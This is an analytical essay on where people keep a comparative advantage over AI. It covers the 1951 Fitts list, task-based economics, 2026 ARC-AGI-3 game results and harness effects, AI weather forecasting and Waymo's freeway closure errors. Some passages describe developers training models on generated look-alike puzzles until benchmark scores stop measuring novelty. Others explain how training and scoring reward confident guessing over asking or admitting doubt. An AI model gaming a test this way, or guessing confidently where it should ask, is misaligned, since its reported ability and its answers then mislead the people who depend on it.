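# Where Humans Keep a Comparative Advantage over AI, and How This Decides Between Automation and Teaming

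## Comparative advantage and the old lists of what people do better

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do much of the same work, including reading contracts, interpreting medical scans and writing software. An organisation that uses AI has to decide, for each kind of work, whether to automate it, leave it to people, or have both take part. Psychologists and engineers have studied such decisions since the 1950s under the name of function allocation. Economists came to them later, through studying how computers affect jobs. Both groups have tended to answer with a list of the strengths of people and those of machines. The most common version today lists novel, ambiguous, context-dependent and physical work as human strengths.

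A list like that can be accurate and still lead to a poor division of labour, because "people are better at this" has two meanings that writing on AI tends to confuse.

### Two meanings of "better"

One party has an absolute advantage in a task if it does the task better, faster or more cheaply than another. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do the task than the other party would. A party can have a comparative advantage even in a task it does worse than the other party. The economist David Ricardo set out the distinction in 1817.

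Suppose an AI can review 20 contracts or settle 4 disputes in an hour, and a person can review 2 contracts or settle 1 dispute. The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But in the time the AI takes to settle a dispute, it could review 5 contracts (20 ÷ 4), while the person could review only 2 in the time they take to settle one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in disputes, and the AI has it in contracts.

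Suppose the person and the AI each work for one hour and must settle one dispute between them. If the person settles it, the AI spends the whole hour on contracts, and they finish 20 contracts and 1 dispute. If the AI settles it, the AI spends a quarter of an hour on the dispute and reviews 15 contracts in the remaining time, while the person reviews 2, for a total of 17 contracts and 1 dispute. The firm therefore reviews 3 more contracts an hour by giving the dispute to the person, even though the AI would settle it faster.

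The person's comparative advantage depends on the AI's time being scarce. Suppose only 15 contracts arrive each hour. The AI can read them in 45 minutes and settle the dispute in the remaining 15 minutes. Settling the dispute no longer keeps the AI from reading any contracts, so the person loses their comparative advantage even though nobody's skill has changed. The same thing happens if the firm can run a second copy of the AI for almost nothing, which is why arguments about wages under AI often depend on the price of computing.

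The example also assumes that the handover takes no time. The AI needs nine minutes to do three contracts, so if briefing the person and taking back the result takes more than nine minutes of the AI's time, the firm does better to let the AI settle the dispute. The example also assumes that the person and the AI settle disputes equally well. If the person's settlements last and the AI's end up back in court, the firm would have to redo the calculation.

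An essay on Econlib, an economics website, applies the same reasoning to radiology. Algorithms have overtaken radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but the computing used for a high-context task, such as deciding whether an abnormality warrants intervention, could instead be used to read thousands of other scans. So the radiologist should keep the high-context work. The argument is sound in form, but the essay gives no figures for either opportunity cost, and a hospital has only so many scans. Once the algorithm has read them all, using it for high-context work no longer takes computing away from other scans in that hospital. The case for the radiologist then has to rest on being better with patients in absolute terms.

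A fair test of skill can establish an absolute advantage. To establish a comparative advantage, we need four measurements, covering the person and the machine on each of two tasks, and we need to know what is scarce. The well-known lists of what people do better don't provide this information.

### A list for air traffic control

The most famous list dates from 1951. The Air Navigation Development Board, an American body planning equipment for increasingly crowded skies, paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked what people and machines should each do in a future control system. Their answer, slightly shortened, was as follows.

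| People appeared to surpass machines at | Machines appeared to surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
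| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgement | |

The evidence for these entries was uneven, and the psychologists admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. The entries on detection and speed of response were backed by measurements. On a dark night the human eye can see a match flare 15 miles away. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. For pattern perception, the report relied on the everyday example of drivers recognising their own cars in any light and under any amount of dust. Judgement meant an experienced controller's ability to handle an unprecedented emergency by drawing on others they had seen or heard about. Induction meant forming a new principle from a mass of data, as Einstein did, and no one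 had built a machine that could do it.

Every entry in the Fitts list is a claim of absolute advantage. Fitts and colleagues wrote that, for any fixed sum of money, one combination of human and machine elements probably works best, but they left the economics aside. They also qualified the list of human strengths by noting that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. Later users of the list have been less careful about this qualification.

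### Rules, tacit knowledge and bottlenecks

Economists drew a similar line by asking what a programmer can get a computer to do. To write an ordinary program, the programmer has to know every step of the task and write it down. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) sorted work by that requirement in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They call a task routine if a worker can do it by following explicit rules, and computers replace workers in such tasks whether they are mental, like bookkeeping, or manual, like a repeated movement on a production line. A routine task in this sense need not be boring or easy. Most people find it hard to multiply large numbers, but the task is routine because it follows explicit rules.

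Non-routine tasks fell into two groups, abstract and manual. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, intuition, creativity and persuasion, and are the main work of managers and professionals. Non-routine manual tasks require adapting to the situation, recognising things by sight and dealing with people in person, as cleaners, cooks and home health aides do.

*Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) explains why some tasks resist automation by drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People have a great deal of tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully state or have never written down. They can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, name a bird from a glimpse, write a persuasive paragraph or think up a hypothesis, but they cannot give the rules for doing so. An engineer cannot program a procedure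 that nobody can state. Autor called this limit Polanyi's paradox, and preferred the name to Moravec's paradox, the related finding that perception and movement are harder for machines than formal reasoning.

He also concluded that when machines make some of a job's tasks cheaper, the tasks that computers cannot do usually gain in value, because most jobs need both kinds. The lists leave this out. A builder with an excavator moves far more earth than one with a shovel, so the builder's guidance and judgement count for more. The gain goes only to workers who supply the part that the machine lacks, so someone who can use a shovel but not an excavator loses.

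The scheme's predictions held up well for the computers of that period. Autor reports that sales, office, production and operative jobs, where routine tasks are concentrated, fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Work at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew. Middle-wage jobs also shrank as a share of employment in all 16 European countries he compared between 1993 and 2010. Autor notes that trade, weaker unions and other forces contributed to these changes, so the figures do not isolate the effect of computers.

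Polanyi's paradox limits only explicit programming, however, and Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to get round it with machines that infer unstated rules from human examples. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had already built a forecast on that possibility in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They argued that machine learning had brought some non-routine work, such as driving, within reach, and that the useful question was which work would remain hard to automate. They named three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, particularly in cluttered or cramped places; creative intelligence, the ability to come up with ideas that are both new and valuable; and social intelligence, which covers negotiating, persuading and caring for people. Together with machine learning researchers, they judged 70 occupations by hand, fitted a statistical model to those judgements using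 nine job characteristics that represented the bottlenecks, and applied it to 702 occupations. The model put 47% of American employment at high risk of automation.

The bottlenecks matter more than the forecast for deciding who should do what, although the forecast drew most of the attention. They show how much the list of human strengths had shrunk. Long-term memory, a human strength in 1951, was no longer included, and perception remained a strength mainly in messy surroundings.

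### Objections to dividing work by list

Designers of human-machine systems nicknamed the 1951 approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected it in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*. Dividing tasks by list makes sense only if a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, which no table of who does what can capture. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

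The contracts example is open to this objection. Presumably the person can settle a dispute an hour partly because of years spent reading contracts. If the AI reads all the contracts from now on, that rate may fall, and the person could lose the comparative advantage. The rate could also rise if the AI's summaries are good. The four numbers that justified the new division of work were measured under the old one. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) is blunter about the whole tradition.

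According to this account, human engineering compared people with machines from the start, then used training, design and automation to make people as reliable as machines.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a scientific theory and judge it by criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and fit with the facts. In their view, it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine surpasses people at it and otherwise have no reason to. Approaches that stress cooperation don't explicitly answer whether to automate a particular function. This seems a fair reply to Dekker and Woods, since somebody has to decide what the machine will do before asking how people will work with it.

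De Winter and Dodou also point out that the 1951 report anticipated much of the later criticism. Fitts and colleagues warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose skill at manual control. They doubted that people could monitor a complex automatic system and take over when it failed, because long inactivity makes people inattentive and a controller who has not followed the traffic cannot step in sensibly. They concluded that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

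In defending the list, De Winter and Dodou concede that it serves to explain decisions designers have already made, not to guide engineering. The regularity they describe is also a rule of absolute advantage. Following it in the contracts example would mean assigning both tasks to the AI and leaving the person idle, for 15 contracts and 1 dispute an hour instead of 20 contracts and 1 dispute. Fitts himself later criticised the list, calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. Researchers still return to it, as Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) did in *Fitts' List Revisited* for a physical task that a person and a robot perform together.

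An older criticism, which de Winter and Dodou trace through the literature, applies more directly to AI. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should do it, and people get whatever is left over. The human column then mostly lists what nobody had managed to specify when the list was written. It can be accurate at that time and still be of very little use for predicting the next decade.

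### What has happened to the human column

Machines have overtaken people, wholly or in part, at most of the things the 1951 list said people did better. Instruments can now register single particles of light, so people have lost their advantage in detection. In pattern perception, machines have overtaken people one task at a time. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could already cite computers that beat people at recognising faces and at lip-reading under certain conditions.

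People have kept only part of the advantage in memory that Fitts listed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues, reports that leading models score above 90% on broad tests of academic knowledge, which covers the storing and recalling that Fitts had in mind. People still have the advantage in learning on the job, because models already in use tend to lose old abilities when engineers train them on new material, and people mostly do not.

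People kept their lead in induction for longer. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, while the leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues still counted induction among the more durable human leads, based on results through the end of 2025, when the best commercial systems remained far below the human baseline. Newer models have since surpassed those systems' results, so the comparison is evidence of a human lead only through 2025.

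Judgement is harder to score. In one comparison that Margondai and colleagues describe, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search for information or consult colleagues, though doctors rely heavily on both to make judgements. The result is good evidence about diagnosis from a written case, but it doesn't show much about the rest of a doctor's job.

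On improvisation, the 1951 report mentioned automatic telephone exchanges that collapsed under overload when human operators would probably have got some calls through. Researchers found a similar weakness in 2025 when they had AI models run a simple simulated business over a long period. Every model had some runs in which it began to fail and never recovered. Those models are now old, so the finding shows a human lead in 2025 but not whether that lead still exists.

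Machines have also changed since the list was written. Fitts and colleagues could count on a machine to do routine work uniformly and with few errors. A language model, the kind of AI that produces text and now much else, can't be counted on in the same way. In the simulated business, the same model did well on one run and badly on the next. The list's entry on routine work described different machines, so it isn't grounds for assuming that AI will be dependable at such work.

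### Full automation and teaming

Fitts and colleagues described four ways to arrange a control system. It could be fully automatic, or automatic with a person monitoring it. Machines could do most of the work and leave certain critical functions to people. Or people could stay in control and use machines to gather, analyse and display the data.

Most present-day discussion only needs to divide that range into full automation and human-AI teaming. In full automation, AI completes a task and no person checks or decides the individual case, though people may still build the system, maintain it and review its overall results. In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI both contribute to a task, by sharing a decision or by dividing cases or steps. Under these definitions, a monitor who looks at each contract before it goes out is part of a team, while a manager who reads a monthly error report is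 supervising full automation. Job titles and the phrase "human oversight" can make it unclear which arrangement a firm has.

To choose between automation and teaming, a firm has to know where its people are still ahead, and the entries on the old lists are too coarse to show this. "Judgement" in the 1951 sense covers new emergencies, incomplete information and experience that the controller has never written down. An AI might cope with one of these and fail at another. If it settles a dispute badly, the cause could be that its training included nothing similar, that its instructions allowed several outcomes, or that the parties had an unwritten understanding. Each cause needs its own test and remedy, and progress on one need not bring progress on the others. The firm therefore has to test the human lead one task characteristic at a time and date every result, starting with novelty, then ambiguity,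 dependence on context, and physical work.

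## Novel situations

At the start of 2026, handling novelty looked like the safest human advantage over AI. In March, the best AI models scored under 1% on a set of unfamiliar video games that members of the public could finish without training. In November, a model scored 100%. How much this result matters for work outside games depends on why novelty is hard for machines and what kind of novelty the games contain.

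### Why a model fitted to the past can fail

Engineers build most current AI systems by adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches a large set of examples. This determines the model's behaviour in situations the examples cover. In other situations, the model produces whatever the fitted weights happen to give. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

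In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. The training examples were all even numbers, such as 1010 and 0100. Asked to copy 1111, a person who has seen two or three of the examples answers 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. Every even binary number ends in 0, so the examples fitted the rule "always end in 0" just as well as "copy the last digit", the rule the person had in mind.

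Engineers could add odd numbers to the training data, but only if someone thought of them in advance. The alternative is a system that works out the rule on the spot from a few examples, as the person did. Large language models have learned from so much text that few written questions are unlike anything in it. This makes them useful, but also makes it hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from learning on the spot or from having seen something similar.

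The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning on the spot. In 2025, people still outscored AI on the visual puzzles of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, but they no longer do. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026 in its score table, *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly contest for programs that run offline rose from 24% to 91%.

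These scores are weaker evidence about novelty than they look. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, explains how a developer can defeat the design of the older ones. The developer has a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then trains it on the reasoning behind the correct answers. A "new" puzzle then closely resembles some in the training data. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the colour numbering from ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the numbering.

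### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No one tells the player the rules, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The AI is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. It has to work out what its actions do by trying them, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

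The designers kept words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. The games rely only on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things can be inside other things and that some objects pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. To make sure luck wouldn't be enough, the designers accepted a level only if random play solved it no more than once in 10,000 tries. They published 25 games for demonstration and kept the other 110 private, and the private games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public games.

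Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes, no instructions and one attempt at each game, and earned a fee plus $5 for every game they finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it independently.

That is the meaning of its often-repeated statement that people can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, shows that all 10 players finished one of the public games, while only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, which are easier than the others, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

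### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, because each action stands for a bit of experience. The score for a level is the ratio of the human action count to the AI's, squared. If the human count is 10, an AI that also takes 10 actions gets 100%, and one that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25%. The foundation stops official runs at five times the human count, here 50 actions, for which the score would be 4%.

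Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An AI that clears only the first three levels, at human pace, scores 6/15, or 40%. One that clears only the first level, the tutorial, scores under 7%. A total below 1% therefore means a model failed to clear the tutorial in most games, or needed several times as many actions as people did.

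The human baseline changed soon after launch. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's result on each level. But in at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the baseline partly reflected that player's luck. ARC Prize replaced it with the median result of the players who had completed the level. It also allowed scores of up to 115% on levels completed very efficiently, so one slightly weak level no longer kept a strong player below 100% overall. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, far too little to explain what came next.

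The median is an easier standard than the second-best player, but it excludes people who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. To score 100%, a model must do as well on every level of every game as the people who completed that level, and hardly any individual would do that.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score among these models, at 0.5%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Newer models did no better that spring; GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to find out why.

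Many of the failures look like distribution shift. The models kept interpreting new games as old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and then used their actions to test rules that didn't apply. They often noticed that a key rotated an object but never worked out what the rotation was for. The models could also succeed with a wrong rule and then keep using it. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be cleared despite the mistake, but the second depended on the real rule, and the model kept applying the wrong one and never recovered.

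In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company, and the higher one from a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory.

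Other companies followed within weeks. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October. For November, it lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. In early December, Faisal reported the corresponding results for three of these models on the standard harness, where they rank in a different order.

| Model and month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best listed score |
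|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Cheap hardware can now run a fairly good player too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard. It runs a compressed version of an open model on a single graphics card, with no internet access. It tries short batches of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files it can read later. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so the system has to learn about each game while playing it.

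Smaller commercial models score much lower on the games. In October and November, ARC Prize listed Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 2.6%. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so skill at the puzzles carries over poorly to the games. A better harness might raise these scores, but a firm that uses a small model to save money can't assume that the model copes with novelty just because the largest models do.

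### What a harness changes

OpenAI set off the argument about harnesses in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble to information the standard harness discarded. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning right after the move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the reasoning behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

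OpenAI kept the system's private reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the system produced about a sixth as much output as before. The new score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

ARC Prize defended its setup by saying that a standard harness without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A more serious reason to be suspicious of custom harnesses is that they can contain human knowledge of the games, in which case the people who wrote them have done part of the learning. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built using a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

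In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues showed in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that existing models could score about 99% on the benchmark's public games with a harness. The harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. The method is general, but the games were public, and the system reran games with low scores using another model and kept the better score. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't accept results on public games as a measure of progress.

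Letting a model remember its earlier thinking is different from giving it hints. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody regards that as an aid. OpenAI's settings gave the model a similar memory but no information about any game. After September, the foundation accepted this distinction in practice by starting to publish both kinds of score.

On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large jump for one summer, and the harness can't explain it. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored in OpenAI's own harness, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage for doing so. TNW also pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum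 effort in the standard harness.

The provider's harness seems more relevant for deciding who should do a job, since it is roughly what a firm would buy. The standard harness result also matters, because a firm whose own software drops the model's earlier reasoning, perhaps to save money, may get the 70% system when it expected the 100% one.

### Two readings of the result

Before launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that solved a game would probably need far more exploration than a person. In September, it admitted that this was true only of brute-force methods. In OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as close to binary, in that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands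 a game's mechanics.

An independent system shows much the same pattern. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of 183 levels in the public games in one run. On those levels, the median ratio of its actions to the human baseline was 0.77. It lost points mainly on levels it never worked out.

On one reading, the general claim that AI can't learn something new from little experience is out of date. The leading models learn an unfamiliar closed world in no more trials than people need, using methods that would have seemed out of reach a year earlier. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, and when the foundation gave it a place to run code, it wrote its own search and planning programs.

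The score leaves out reasoning because it counts only moves in the game as actions. A model can consider thousands of possible moves without lowering its score, while the human testers had no code or even a scratch pad. Counting trials is the right measure for work where each trial is expensive or dangerous, but in other work the total cost may matter more. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers cost about $13 per attempt, or roughly $35 per finished game after adding the $5 bonus and allowing for failed attempts on the public games. The AI therefore used fewer actions than the human testers but cost more per game. People would cost more on the harder private games, and AI prices have tended to fall, so the September 2026 cost gap may not last.

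The games are also unusually orderly for novel situations, with several properties that a new kind of customer complaint lacks. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and closed-ended, and that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one careful experiment is enough to learn what that action does there. Every game has a solution, the player can restart a level, and nothing outside the grid interferes.

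Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different conditions. The games show that AI can learn a new rule quickly when the rule is stable and feedback is clear, but not how well it does when feedback is late, noisy or missing. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found something similar in general use. He judged the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He wrote that the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to plan around.

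### A new result in a familiar situation

In autumn 2026, AI produced results that no person had achieved. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

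A system capable of this cannot necessarily cope with every new situation, because finding a new result is different from handling a new situation. Someone who tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis is looking for a new result in a very familiar situation, where the definitions are fixed, a large literature covers related work, and each step is either valid or not. A driver who comes upon an overturned lorry in a tunnel is in a new situation, even though the right response, to stop and keep clear, is well known.

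By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about whether every network of a certain kind has a set of loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. But the same model scored 7.8% on the unfamiliar games, and even with its memory restored, it did worse on the public games than an average person is estimated to do.

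*ARC-AGI-3* offers an explanation, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field if their training covers the field's knowledge and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics meets both conditions about as well as any field. The paper, dated April 2026, also described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as well beyond our reach. It is debatable whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shifts a paradigm, but the paper's claim should now be cited only with its date.

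The proofs don't test the ability to choose a question, because mathematicians had stated these problems long before. The foundation plans to test part of this ability with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas, not only known ones. Until there are results, the claim that humans lead in invention is a guess.

### Storms stronger than any in the record

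Weather forecasting tests how well AI handles novel situations in the real world. An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere changes by training on decades of past weather, while a conventional model calculates those changes from the equations of physics. The equations hold for a storm of any strength, but the AI model can draw only on what it learned from the storms in the record.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested a consequence of this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data. For another, they created artificial gray swans by removing every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the upper part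 of the five-step scale of hurricane strength. They then used both versions to forecast real Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. But the version trained without strong storms failed on the Category 5 storms because it could not extrapolate from weaker ones. Average accuracy did not reveal this failure, which should worry anyone who buys a model on that basis.

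When the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill because it had learned from strong storms in other basins. However, it could not forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

In the 2026 hurricane season, by contrast, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts through 6 September, by up to 30% at five days ahead, as the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts. The model therefore had an absolute advantage over some of the best forecasters in the world, at least in predicting paths.

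The two findings are compatible. Sun and colleagues studied a different, older model and deliberately removed the strong storms. Most storms in any one season resemble earlier ones, so a season of good forecasts shows that the model handles the usual range, including new combinations within it. It is little evidence of how the model would handle a storm stronger than any on record.

Forecasters at the center still decide the official forecast, and the center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools (Agence France-Presse, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). No forecaster has seen a storm beyond the record either, but forecasters can also consult physical models, which don't depend on the record in the same way. Forecasters therefore provide only part of the protection against novel storms, by noticing when DeepMind's model and the physical models disagree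 and deciding which to believe.

### Closed roads

Driving is the clearest recent case of a system that is better than people on average but worse in some unusual situations. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. The company analysed over 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, but the number of miles is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

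According to the same article, several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of California freeway that was closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept driving in cities. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026).

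Road closures are hard for a driving system because their layout differs every time. Cones move, temporary signs contradict painted lines, and a police car parked across a lane means something different from one parked at the kerb. Unlike a player in the ARC games, the system can't restart the level. Most human drivers need no special skill to handle a closure because they understand what the people who closed the road want them to do.

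Nearly all of the 270 million miles in the injury record were ordinary driving, where a machine that never gets drunk, tired or distracted has a large advantage. Rare situations barely affect the average injury rate, and failures that injure nobody don't affect it at all. That average is a better guide than the closures for a passenger choosing how to get home, but it may not be enough for a regulator, because all the cars run the same software. When a human driver misreads a closure, only one car is involved, but several Waymo cars made the same mistake at the same kind of place.

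Waymo explains in *Fleet response* (2024) that a car in an unfamiliar situation can send a question, such as which lanes are closed, to a remote worker who sees what the car's cameras see. The worker answers or suggests a path but doesn't steer or brake. The car remains in control and can decline the suggestion. By the definitions used here, most of a ride is full automation, but it becomes human-AI teaming when a person contributes to a decision.

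This arrangement uses a human strength with little labor, since one worker can serve many cars if each rarely needs help. But it depends on the car detecting when it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one will not send a request, just as the network in Marcus's example gave no sign of trouble when it answered 1110. The worker then has no chance to apply their understanding of road closures. The rule for passing cases to a person therefore matters a great deal, and a rule based on the system's own confidence is likely to be least reliable in the situations that are newest to it.

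## Ambiguous instructions and evidence

A driving system at a closed road faces a situation nobody planned for. In much office work, the situation is familiar but the available information fits more than one answer.

Sometimes the instructions are ambiguous. If a manager asks for "last quarter's complaints by region", the assistant could sort them by where the customers live or by which sales office handled them. This task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions fit several results but the person who gave them wants only some of those. In other cases the instructions are clear but the evidence supports several conclusions. For example, a patient's cough and a faint shadow on their chest X-ray could mean pneumonia or a tumour.

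The manager knows which table they want, so a short question is enough to find out. The doctor has to work with a shadow nobody can yet identify, judging how likely each explanation is and adjusting that judgement by the right amount when the next result arrives. An AI could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

### Why models answer instead of asking

Developers train current models partly on tasks with one checkable answer, such as mathematics problems or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Usually nobody is there to answer questions, so a model that stops to ask what an ambiguous instruction means fails the check, whereas a model that guesses sometimes passes. Over many tasks, this teaches the model to proceed without asking.

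Most tests of finished models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right, but few tests have such a penalty. Margondai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kalai and others, who argue that the usual ways of training and testing models reward confident guesses over abstaining.

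Test designers also tend to remove ambiguity on purpose. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems, was drawn from a larger set after human reviewers flagged problems with vague descriptions or faulty tests for removal. The cleaned set measures programming skill more fairly, but a model can get a perfect score without needing to ask for clarification.

### When a question is worth asking

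A question is worth asking when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant has misread the manager's request, and redoing the work would take 60 minutes. Guessing then wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so a question that takes 5 minutes is worth asking. It would be worth asking at any chance of misreading above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%.

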